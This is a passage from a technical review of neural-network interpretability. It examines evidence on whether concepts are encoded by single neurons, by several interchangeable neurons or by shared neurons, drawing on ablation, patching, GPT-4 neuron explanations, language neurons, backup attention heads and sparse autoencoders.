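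Even so, the classes did not usually depend on one unit. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Selectivity was also a poor guide to which units mattered. A review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy its removal caused in any class. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

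Ablating one unit can also have a misleadingly small effect if other units carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos made this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) when discussing why earlier ablation studies conflicted. Morcos and colleagues had already described how dropout, a common training method that randomly switches units off, could produce such copies. A network can keep working under dropout by copying information into just enough units to withstand the amount of dropout used in training.

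Leavitt and Morcos therefore asked whether networks need to learn selective units at all. As they explain in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they penalized class selectivity during training, which avoids the problem of redundancy in trained networks. In a follow-up, they found that networks with less selective units were more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the images. This makes it hard to argue that image classifiers benefit from giving each class its own neuron, though they may still benefit from neurons for simpler features such as edges or beds.

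### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Researchers have no ready list of concepts, like a set of class labels, to test against the neurons of a language model, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the search for descriptions. GPT-4 read pieces of text along with the activations of a neuron from GPT-2 XL, a much older language model, and wrote a short description of what activates it, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activations, and the score reflected how closely the predictions matched the real ones.

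OpenAI did this for all 307,200 of the model's neurons. About 1,000 explanations, roughly a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

A neuron could score low because it has no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. Both probably contributed to the low scores. GPT-4's explanations were part of the problem. They were worse than those written by people, and scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neuron responded to them. But scores also rose for models trained with different activation functions, which suggests that some kinds of neurons are easier to describe than others.

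High-scoring explanations can also be unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested each explanation in two ways. In the observational test, they checked whether the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept, which requires high recall and high precision. In the intervention test, they checked whether the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects the model's behaviour through that neuron. Even the explanations in which GPT-4's method had most confidence had high error rates on the first test, and their neurons showed little or no causal effect on the second.

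These results count more directly against the explanations than against the neurons, since a neuron with a wrong label could still encode some other concept cleanly. But anyone who cites a high-scoring explanation as evidence that a single neuron encodes a concept now has to explain why it should pass tests that the others failed. The score mostly measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active. A loose description such as "movies and entertainment" can do that quite well on ordinary text and still be wrong about many particular inputs. Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, noticed during the project that the explanations were too broad.

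### Searching for the most selective neuron

Another approach starts with a fixed list of concepts and looks for the neuron that best matches each one. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applies this approach to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The model was given records of emergency patients and predicted four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts were groups of diagnostic codes. The paper treats the 192 coordinates of the vectors produced by each of the model's 12 layers as neurons, 2,304 in all, though they are not necessarily neurons by this report's definition.

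They measured how much information each neuron's activation carried about each concept. They then gave each neuron-concept pair a score of −log p, where p is the fraction of all neurons that carried at least as much information about that concept. The score is high when few neurons carry that much. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its score for that concept divided by the sum of its scores for all concepts. For example, a neuron that scores 6 for one concept and a total of 2 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.75 for the first concept.

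Most neurons were not selective for anything on the list. The most selective neuron, in the last layer, had a selectivity of 0.73 for the code for congenital malformations. In the hospitalisation task, the best candidate reached 0.62 for transport accidents. Both results were statistically significant, but the best results in the other two tasks, 0.53 and 0.30, were not. Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found some moderately selective neurons but no true grandmother cells.

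Even a score of 0.73 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on how a neuron ranks against other neurons, and a neuron could rank first for a concept while carrying little information about it. The score also covers only the concepts on the list. The input features most closely linked to the supposed malformation neuron were past intensive care admissions, heart rate and an underactive thyroid, which could equally indicate a patient who is often ill. Knauer and Rodner did not alter the neurons, so there is no evidence on whether TabPFN uses any of them to represent a concept.

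A search through thousands of neurons also tends to find some that look selective by luck. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 open language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In one representative model, they looked for the neuron that best separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. The neuron's mean activations for the two groups differed by about six standard deviations on the sentences used to choose it, but by about two on new sentences. For several concepts, the chosen neuron did worse than neurons they chose the same way for meaningless groupings of sentences.

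A gap of six standard deviations between the neuron's mean activations with and without the concept gives much higher precision than a gap of two. Precision here is the share of inputs activating the neuron that contain the concept. If activations are normally distributed, the neuron counts as active above the midpoint between the two means, and the concept appears in 1% of inputs, then a gap of six gives a precision of about 88%. A gap of two gives about 5%, even though the neuron still catches 84% of the inputs with the concept.

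Wu and colleagues also tried forcing the most selective neurons to stay active. This made the model's output worse but did not introduce the concept. Adding a direction spread across the residual stream worked much better. A moderate amount of a "Paris" direction changed a story about a woman looking out at her garden so that she looked out at the Eiffel Tower instead, and the writing remained fluent. Forcing a neuron to stay active might fail to introduce Paris even if the neuron helps represent it, because an unnaturally high activation can disrupt everything else that depends on that neuron. But a downstream unit that detected Paris from this neuron alone should have responded.

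### Altering groups of neurons

The largest effects come from altering many neurons together. Wu and colleagues used 44 sentences in each language to look for neurons that matter to Chinese or English. They ranked neurons by activation times the gradient of the model's loss, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the model's predictions. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured the effect on held-out sentences.

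In one example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, removing the Chinese-selective neurons raised the average surprisal of a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats and that of an English sentence by only 0.5. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the next word or piece of a word, so this probability fell by a factor of about 44,000 for the Chinese sentence and about 1.6 for the English one. The example is fairly typical of the model. Across the test sentences, removing these neurons raised average surprisal by 9.8 nats more for Chinese than for English.

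Removing English-selective neurons from Llama-3.1-8B hurt Chinese slightly more than English, but the difference of 0.7 nats was not distinguishable from zero. Removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, while removing English-selective neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

The pattern also depended on how Wu and colleagues chose the neurons. In nine models, they also ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the two languages instead of by their estimated contribution to the loss. With this ranking, the Chinese effect was significant in seven models instead of nine, and an English effect appeared in seven. A neuron can be very active on Chinese text without mattering much to the model's predictions on that text, so the two rankings give different neurons. The safest conclusion is that some neurons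 in these models matter more for one language than for another.

None of this shows that one neuron encodes Chinese. Wu and colleagues removed between 0.05% and 1% of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its MLPs, so even the smallest group has about 230. Each neuron might respond to different Chinese characters or phrases, which would make the group closer to a disjunctive code that divides the cases. Several neurons might duplicate each other, or they might all take part in other concepts that are common in Chinese text. Removing the whole group would damage the model's Chinese whichever of these is true. To support a single-neuron claim, researchers would have to alter the neurons one at a time and find that one accounts for most of the effect. A case such as the French-language neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found by sparse probing is therefore more relevant than any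 large group.

It is also unclear whether the removed neurons are specific to Chinese, because English was the only other language tested. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared the full distribution of each neuron's activations across seven languages in the same model, and selected neurons whose activations for one or more languages differed from the rest. Of the neurons associated with Chinese, 93.3% were also associated with another language. The largest group, 57.6% of the total, was shared by Chinese and Japanese, which have many written characters in common.

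The researchers then replaced the selected neurons' activations with their averages on other languages. On Wikipedia text, replacing the few neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01. Replacing the 232 neurons that Chinese shared with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The two studies used different methods, so they may not have picked the same neurons. But a neuron that responds to both Chinese and Japanese would look perfectly selective in a test with only Chinese and English sentences, and its measured precision would fall sharply if the test included Japanese.

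Replacing a neuron's activation with an average from other languages can change it a lot, and a large enough change to any neuron might do harm. The seven-language study controlled for this by changing random neurons by the same number of standard deviations. This raised loss on the target language by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected single-language neurons. The choice of neurons therefore mattered far more than the size of the change. This is strong evidence that the selected groups have a specific role, though the control did not test individual neurons.

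The language of a text is an unusually easy concept to test, since almost every word reveals it. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied more abstract concepts, the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists measure with questionnaires. They showed language models 60 statements from one of these questionnaires and asked which trait each statement described. For each trait, they ranked neurons by how well their activations separated statements about that trait from the rest. They then set the activations of the neurons for a different trait to the top of their usual range and those for the correct trait to the bottom.

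In Llama-3-8B, altering 30% of the neurons in layer 16 this way made a probe detect the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The model's written answers were harder to change. When Harada and Hamada altered 30% of neurons across the whole model, the intended trait appeared in the answers up to about half the time, and the effects varied widely. Extraversion was the easiest to produce, and attempts to produce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead. Altering only the neurons in layer 16 almost never produced the intended trait in the answers.

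The probe and the written answers can be expected to differ. The neurons write into the residual stream that the probe reads, and the researchers chose them because they were good at separating the trait labels the probe had learned, so pushing them to extreme values should move the probe. The written answers depend on the model's later layers, which may put weight on other neurons or partly cancel the change. These groups are also too large to fit easily with a local code. In this model, 30% of the neurons in one layer is about 4,300, and 30% of all MLP neurons is about 138,000.

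### One neuron with several activation ranges

Requiring a neuron to "fire" on its concept assumes that a high activation signals the concept and a low one signals its absence. But in the seven-language study, between 63% and 72% of the English-only neurons had a *negative* average activation on English text, which is possible because the activation function in these models lets values drop slightly below zero. Methods that count how often a neuron is positive miss these neurons, yet they still affect the output. Moving English neurons to their non-English averages, along with adjusting the target language's neurons, switched the model's output from English to the target language 75% of the time with the negative neurons and 15% of the time with the positive ones. A downstream unit can give a negative neuron a negative weight, so it seems reasonable to extend the definition to count a distinctively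 low activation as a signal.

A harder case is a neuron that signals different concepts at different activation strengths. Goh and colleagues had noticed that some CLIP neurons behave differently at medium and strong activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues propose that this is common in language models. They recorded activations on texts from several categories, such as world news, sport, business and technology, and found that a neuron's activations within each category roughly followed a bell curve. If these curves overlap little, each category has its own range. One neuron in a Llama model activated moderately on core technology stories, more strongly on stories that mixed technology with business, and more weakly on stories with elements of sport or world news.

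As in the TabPFN study, these "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output vector. Haider and colleagues first showed that the same coordinates tend to be important for several categories. In GPT-2, the 30% of coordinates with the largest average activations (ignoring sign) for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with those for negative reviews. Random selection would produce an overlap of about 30%. But some of the excess may come from coordinates that are large on all text, so the overlap is not clear evidence that the shared coordinates represent both kinds of review.

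The activation ranges overlap more than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes the overlap as minimal. Haider and colleagues compared each neuron's activations for every pair of categories. The table gives the percentage of comparisons with low overlap (below 25%) and high overlap (above 75%).

| Model | Encyclopedia topics: low / high | Emotions: low / high | News topics: low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
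| BERT | 85.9 / 3.8 | 56.1 / 11.8 | 52.3 / 12.9 |
| GPT-2 | 66.7 / 9.4 | 22.0 / 25.9 | 22.9 / 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.8 / 23.7 | 4.4 / 41.7 | 17.9 / 28.1 |

The separation is clear in BERT but often poor in Llama. For emotions, only about one in 23 of Llama's comparisons showed low overlap. One likely reason for the difference is that BERT and GPT-2 had extra training to sort texts into these exact categories, and the measurements come from the second-to-last layer, where that training should pull the categories apart. Llama did not have this training, so its results are probably a better guide to how an ordinary language model arranges concepts.

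Haider and colleagues also tested whether altering a range is more precise than ablating the whole neuron. For each category, they set an activation to zero only when it fell within 2.5 standard deviations of the category's mean. In GPT-2, removing an encyclopedia topic by ablating whole neurons reduced accuracy on the other topics by 15.4 percentage points, while removing it by range reduced their accuracy by only 1.5. Both methods reduced accuracy on the removed topic by about 80 points. In Llama, removing a news topic reduced accuracy on the other topics by 66 points with whole neurons and 48 with ranges. The ranges clearly carry some information that whole-neuron ablation ignores, but the large loss on other topics in Llama means they did not isolate a concept. These experiments also altered 30% or 50% of the coordinates at once, so they can't show that a range in a single neuron holds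 a concept.

A neuron can have different average activations for different categories and still encode only one concept. In all 17 of their models, Wu and colleagues found neurons whose activations followed the size of a number in the prompt. In some of these neurons, the activation rises or falls steadily as the number grows. The activations for 3 and 30 then fall in different ranges, but it makes more sense to say that the neuron encodes one quantity than that it has a separate code for each number. The technology neuron might similarly follow a single property that is stronger in business stories than in sports stories, such as how much a text is about products and companies.

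How downstream units read the neuron can help to settle the question. Like the temperature detectors described earlier, a single ReLU unit can respond only above some level of the activation h or only below one, so detecting a middle range takes several units. For example, a later neuron could compute

ReLU(h − 1) − 2·ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 3)

which peaks when h is 2 and is zero when h is below 1 or above 3. If researchers found downstream units that combine a neuron's activation in this way, and the result drove behaviour specific to technology, that would be good evidence that the network treats the middle range as a signal of its own. The neuron would still not be a single-neuron code as defined here, because it would be active for several concepts and different readers would use it to detect different ones. It would be closer to a divergent code, with the unusual feature that the readers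 differ in which levels of one neuron they respond to instead of in which neurons they combine.

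## Several neurons, any of which can signal the concept

One of the clearest examples of a disjunctive code comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the weights between its neurons and found that it detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, in two mirrored pathways that run through three layers. Later neurons respond to either pathway, so they detect a dog head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues called this "unioning over cases".

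### Why the dog-head circuit is an OR

Let h_L and h_R be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing detector. A simplified version of the neuron that ignores direction computes

ReLU(w_L h_L + w_R h_R + b)

Both weights are positive, so activity in either detector raises the neuron's input. The weights alone don't make it an OR, because a neuron that fires only when both detectors are active can have the same weights and a lower bias. But the two pathways inhibit each other, so the left-facing and right-facing detectors should seldom both be strongly active at the same place in an image. A neuron that needed both would hardly ever fire. Since this one responds to heads facing either way, one detector must be enough.

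The inhibition makes the circuit a slightly unusual OR. Suppose l and r measure the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and k is the strength of the inhibition:

h_L = ReLU(l − k·r) and h_R = ReLU(r − k·l)

If only one kind of evidence is present, with strength 1, then h_L + h_R is 1. If both are present, the sum is 2(1 − k), which is 2 without inhibition, 1 if k is one half, and 0 if k is 1. When k is 1, the circuit computes an exclusive OR (XOR), which responds to either input alone but not to both. Olah and colleagues note that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties. This probably helps keep the network from responding to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout that fits neither direction. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this circuit, because a detector for such jumbles would have been much simpler.

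The weights also depend on position. Left-facing and right-facing heads excite the neuron from regions that extend in different directions from its centre, so the snout is at the same point in both cases.

The left-facing and right-facing detectors form a disjunctive code for dog heads, with each covering one orientation. The neuron that takes input from them is closer to a single-neuron code, so the same network encodes one concept differently at different depths. The evidence comes mainly from the weights and from images that activate the neurons. Olah and colleagues left testing this by editing the weights to later work, and they mention that parts of a head also influence the later detectors by more direct routes. Ablating the left-facing detectors might therefore weaken the response to left-facing heads without eliminating it.

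A concept can be divided among several neurons without the code being disjunctive. InceptionV1 also has a family of curve detectors, each of which responds most strongly to a different orientation. Together they cover the full circle, so the inputs that activate at least one of them roughly match the concept "curve". But the later neurons that Olah and colleagues describe use these detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. These shapes depend on which curves appear where, so the curve detectors aren't interchangeable inputs to a circle detector, for example.

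### One neuron that responds to several concepts

A disjunctive code divides one concept among several neurons. The reverse also happens, when one neuron responds to any of several concepts. Both involve an OR, but in the reverse case the OR is over the inputs that activate one neuron, rather than over several neurons that a later unit combines.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) studied this case in ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise places. They extended the Network Dissection method, which finds the single best label for a unit, to search for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. The original method labelled one of the 512 units "bullring", with an intersection over union of 0.05. A ten-part formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised this to 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports fields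 in general.

The mean score across all units rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. Some of this improvement was guaranteed, because a bigger set of formulas can't do worse than the smaller set it contains. Even the higher score is low, since a formula with 18% precision and 18% recall would reach it.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas that combined obviously related labels, such as several kinds of tower. Another 10 had formulas that followed the pattern "A but not B", such as water that isn't blue.

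The labels for the other 28 looked unrelated, but the images had something in common. For example, the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" fitted a neuron that seems to detect vertical rails. The formula used OR only because the researchers had no label for vertical rails. Conversely, a neuron with a one-word description may combine several distinct detectors, as the dog-head neuron does. The logical form of a description is therefore weak evidence of how the network computes.

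### Removing and restoring neurons

Interventions are more informative than descriptions. Suppose two neurons have activation 1 whenever a dog is present, and compare three readers:

| Neurons active | OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − h₁ − h₂) | Sum: ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | AND: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows the effect of ablation when read from top to bottom, and the effect of restoring activity when read from bottom to top. Removing one neuron leaves the OR unchanged but abolishes the AND, and removing both neurons abolishes the OR too. Restoring one neuron from the bottom row brings back the OR but not the AND, which needs both neurons.

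The middle column shows that the simple disjunctive reader defined earlier, ReLU(h₁ + h₂), computes a sum, so losing one neuron halves its output. A single ReLU has no upper limit, so it can't give the flat response of a strict OR, and the formula in the OR column needs an extra step. If later units need only a weak signal, the sum will still behave like an OR in practice.

In language models, researchers often make such changes by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, which they call noising, tests which components the model needs to answer "Rome". Denoising copies activations from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run and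 tests which components are enough to restore "Rome". Patching has an advantage over setting activations to zero because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

Noising one component at a time finds both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR, and denoising does the opposite. Many searches for circuits only remove components. If two neurons duplicate each other perfectly, removing either one alone will have no effect, and such a search may discard both.

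The test works differently when each neuron covers different cases. A photograph of a left-facing dog activates only the left-facing detector, so ablating that detector could abolish the response, just as it would in a single-neuron code for left-facing dogs. To reveal the OR, a researcher could silence that detector and force the right-facing one on. If the later neuron still detects a dog, the two detectors are interchangeable for that neuron.

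### AND and OR gates in GPT-2

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort the connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. These connections ran between MLPs and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention module), not between individual neurons. They assigned connections found only by a noising search to AND gates, those found only by a denoising search to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates, which correspond to the sum in the table.

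One of their tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They removed one or two connections into the same component, repeating this 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These results match the definitions, but the sorting already used closely related tests, so they are more a consistency check than independent evidence.

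The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same known function, which suggests that the heads are backups for one another. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern seen earlier in the text, needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and one that tracks the previous word.

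OR gates also explain why some searches find a different circuit each time they are run. A small circuit needs only one input to an OR gate, so a method that searches for small circuits keeps just one, chosen more or less at random. With one method and circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs of circuits found by noising alone differed in about 90 more connections, on average, than pairs found by combining noising and denoising.

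It is unclear how common OR gates are. One search method found nearly equal numbers of all three gates, while the others found far fewer OR gates than ADDER gates. The sorting also assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should be the same size. If one is much larger, many ADDER connections are misclassified. The proportions therefore probably depend as much on the search method as on GPT-2. Researchers still use the three-way division, for instance in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change in later training.

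### Backups and counterweights

Later components of a language model can partly compensate for an ablated one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for factual knowledge and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the original answer. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, downstream changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

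Dropout can't be the only cause of such compensation, because this model had none in training.

Some of the compensation occurred without another component taking over the ablated attention layer's job. Late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer contributed less to that answer. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to an answer's score and an MLP responds by subtracting 4. Ablating the attention layer removes both contributions, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, which looks like 40% compensation. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs.

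GPT-2 provides stronger evidence of backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads that copy the right name to the output in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing all three reduces the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads, and removing these as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. The separate effects would be zero if the heads were perfect duplicates, so they overlap only partly.

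Gong and colleagues prove that measuring activations, gradients and the effects of ablation in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They instead measure how much the effect of ablating each head grows after they remove the three main heads. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking did slightly worse than chance, which shows that the backups respond to the loss of those particular heads rather than to damage in general.

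Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that even apparent backups may be counterweights that were working all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it was a single neuron. They then changed these neurons' signal by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component supported the right answer. They described this contribution as

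E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is how strongly the component responds to the main neurons, and "own" is its contribution when those neurons are neutral. The contributions changed steadily, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope. The slope was negative for 52 of those, so they worked against the main signal. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

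This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in the tasks they tested, but it doesn't rule out backups. Suppose a component has own = 2 and γ = −2. It contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the main signal is neutral. When the signal is neutral, the main neurons carry no information about the answer, so the component must get its information by another route. This component is a dormant backup even though it follows the linear law perfectly. Gong and colleagues found that, after the main heads were gone, holding the responding heads at their original outputs sharply worsened performance. This doesn't settle whether those heads are backups either, because holding their outputs fixed would also stop a counterweight from relaxing.

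A network can probably compensate for a removed attention head in two ways at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that had been suppressing the answer almost completely stopped doing so.

Each neuron in a disjunctive code signals the concept in the intact network, at least in some cases. A dormant backup fits this definition poorly because it signals the concept only after something else has failed, which normally would never happen. All the backups in these studies of names and facts are heads or whole layers, so the studies don't show what the individual neurons in them do.

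A model's ability to work without many of its parts is even weaker evidence that several of them signal the same concept. The survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2019 result in which a translation model kept 92% of its performance with only 17% of its attention heads. Some of the removed heads may have been duplicates, but others may have done little that mattered for the test.

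### Redundancy across a whole layer

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, measured how much the neurons in a layer repeat one another. They used the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations, which are the amounts of variance along a set of perpendicular directions, sorted from largest to smallest. Two neurons that each have variance 1 give eigenvalues of 1 and 1 if they are independent, but 2 and 0 if they are exact copies, because all the variation then lies along one direction. A steep fall in the eigenvalues therefore suggests redundancy.

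The kth eigenvalue is often roughly proportional to k^α. With α = −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = −2 it has a hundredth. In an image network trained without dropout, Marshall and Kirchner found that α was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle, and fell below −1 again near the end. They interpreted this as more redundancy in the early and late layers. More dropout generally made the spectrum steeper, which makes sense if a network protects information by copying it. In a language model, α stayed above −1 at every depth, which suggests relatively little redundancy of this kind.

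The eigenvalue spectrum of a layer's activations provides little evidence against disjunctive codes in language models. Suppose two neurons divide a concept, and each has activation 1 on a different 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.10 and 0.08, almost the same as for independent neurons, even though any downstream unit that adds their activations computes their OR. The spectrum can therefore reveal neurons that duplicate each other, but not neurons that divide a concept between them. It also averages over everything the layer represents, so a few duplicated neurons for an important concept would hardly change it. A steep spectrum can also have causes other than duplicated neurons. For example, natural images have a power-law spectrum with exponent α near −1 before any network processes them.

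### Concepts split among latents

Because of the feature splitting described earlier, sparse autoencoders seem to provide many examples of disjunctive codes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, for example, a dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 latents had three.

Both dictionaries were applied to the same activations from the same language model, so the number of latents can't be the number of units that the model uses for base64. Splitting does show that the activations distinguish different cases of base64 to some extent, since otherwise the larger dictionary would have nothing to separate. But the model might still represent what those cases have in common along a single direction.

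Suppose every case has a shared component b and a smaller component of its own, perpendicular to b and half as long. A dictionary with one latent per case would learn directions with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.8. A downstream unit that reads along b would respond to every case without an OR. If the model gave each case an unrelated direction, the similarities would be near zero, and a unit that responded to all the cases would have to combine them. Both arrangements could produce the same set of latents and the same union of active sets.

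Feature absorption is a more misleading kind of division. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along one direction, s, and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction of the same length, t. On the word "short", its activations are s + t. The autoencoder could represent this with two latents, each with activation 1, for a total of 2, or with one latent that points along s + t and needs an activation of only √2. Training favors the single latent because it rewards using fewer latents or less total activation. The latent for "starts with S" then does not activate on "short", even though the model fully represents that the word starts with S.

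The general latent and the latent for "short" now cover the concept between them, like neurons in a disjunctive code, but this division exists only in the dictionary. In this example, the model itself has a single direction for "starts with S" that is present on every such word, and a downstream unit can read it directly. Ablating the general latent would leave intact the model's information that "short" starts with S, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had a backup.

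So neither splitting nor absorption alone is evidence that the model uses a disjunctive code. The most useful further tests would be to compare the latents' directions and to check whether downstream units in the original network combine the cases with positive weights.

### Interchangeable neurons for facts

The closest to direct evidence in language models comes from research on individual facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) introduced a method that ranks MLP neurons by how much they contribute to a model's answer to a factual question. The method identified about four neurons per fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, so other parts of the model must also have supported the answer.

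In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that could stand in for one another. They called a set of neurons "degenerate", a term from biology, if suppressing only some of them barely changed the answer's probability but suppressing all of them lowered it substantially. This is the OR column of the truth table. Checking every set would take far too long, so they considered only pairs. Because they chose the pairs by this test, the pairs' behaviour on it can't count as independent confirmation.

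*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, compared neuron pairs found by the earlier method with groups found by a new one. In GPT-2, suppressing both neurons in the earlier pairs lowered the answer's probability by only 0.9%. The new method grouped neurons by the strength of their connections and kept the groups that could each express the fact alone. Suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. In one example with four groups, the figures were 12% and 92%.

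Suppressing more neurons should do more damage anyway, so the important finding is that most of the damage came when the last group was suppressed too. When the researchers grouped the neurons with a standard clustering method instead, suppressing some of the groups caused average damage of 34% and suppressing all of them caused 39%, so the grouping clearly mattered. But the new method selected groups partly for being sufficient alone. And even if any one group can signal the concept, the neurons within a group may be arranged differently. For example, a group may be conjunctive, meaning that all its neurons are necessary.

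There is little direct evidence that large language models use disjunctive codes. To establish one, researchers would have to show that several individual neurons each respond almost only to the concept, that the same downstream units read them, and that any one of them is enough to signal the concept. The experiments on facts come close to meeting only the last requirement, and only for groups of neurons rather than individual ones. The 2023 study suggests that interchangeable neurons may also help store other facts, which would make them partly shared as well as partly duplicated.

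Examples may be scarce more because they are hard to find than because they are rare. The MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, too many to ablate one by one. Copying one neuron's activation at a time from a run with the concept into a run without it would take only one test per neuron for a given pair of prompts, and should find neurons that can signal the concept alone. This search would also find neurons that are the only one encoding a concept, so the next step would be to ablate the candidates from a normal run, first separately and then together.

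## Shared neurons in theory and in small trained networks

The same neurons in a layer can also encode several concepts, as in a divergent code. In small networks, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check when training produces this arrangement and how much the network gains from it.

### How many features fit

If each feature has its own neuron, a layer of n neurons can represent n features. If each feature instead has its own set of k neurons, the number of available sets is

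C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five.

A network can't use all of these sets together, because many of them are nearly the same. The sets {1,2,3,4,5} and {1,2,3,4,6} have four neurons in common, so a reader for the first feature receives four-fifths of its usual input whenever the second is present. If any two sets may share at most one neuron, each pair of neurons can belong to only one set. There are 4,950 pairs, and each set of five contains ten of them, so the network can represent at most 4,950/10 = 495 features. Under this limit, sharing allows at most about five times as many features as dedicated neurons would, rather than 750,000 times as many.

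Limiting the overlap to one neuron makes the readers fairly reliable. If a reader adds up its five neurons and subtracts 4, and activity from different features adds, then its own feature brings the sum to at least 5 before the subtraction. Every other active feature adds at most 1, so the reader can respond wrongly only if at least five of them are active at once. If sets could share two neurons, the limit would rise to 16,170 features, but three active features could then be enough to make a reader respond wrongly.

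The number of features active at once therefore limits sharing much more than the total number does. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for features that lie along arbitrary directions. For one fixed linear map to recover every feature to a given accuracy, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

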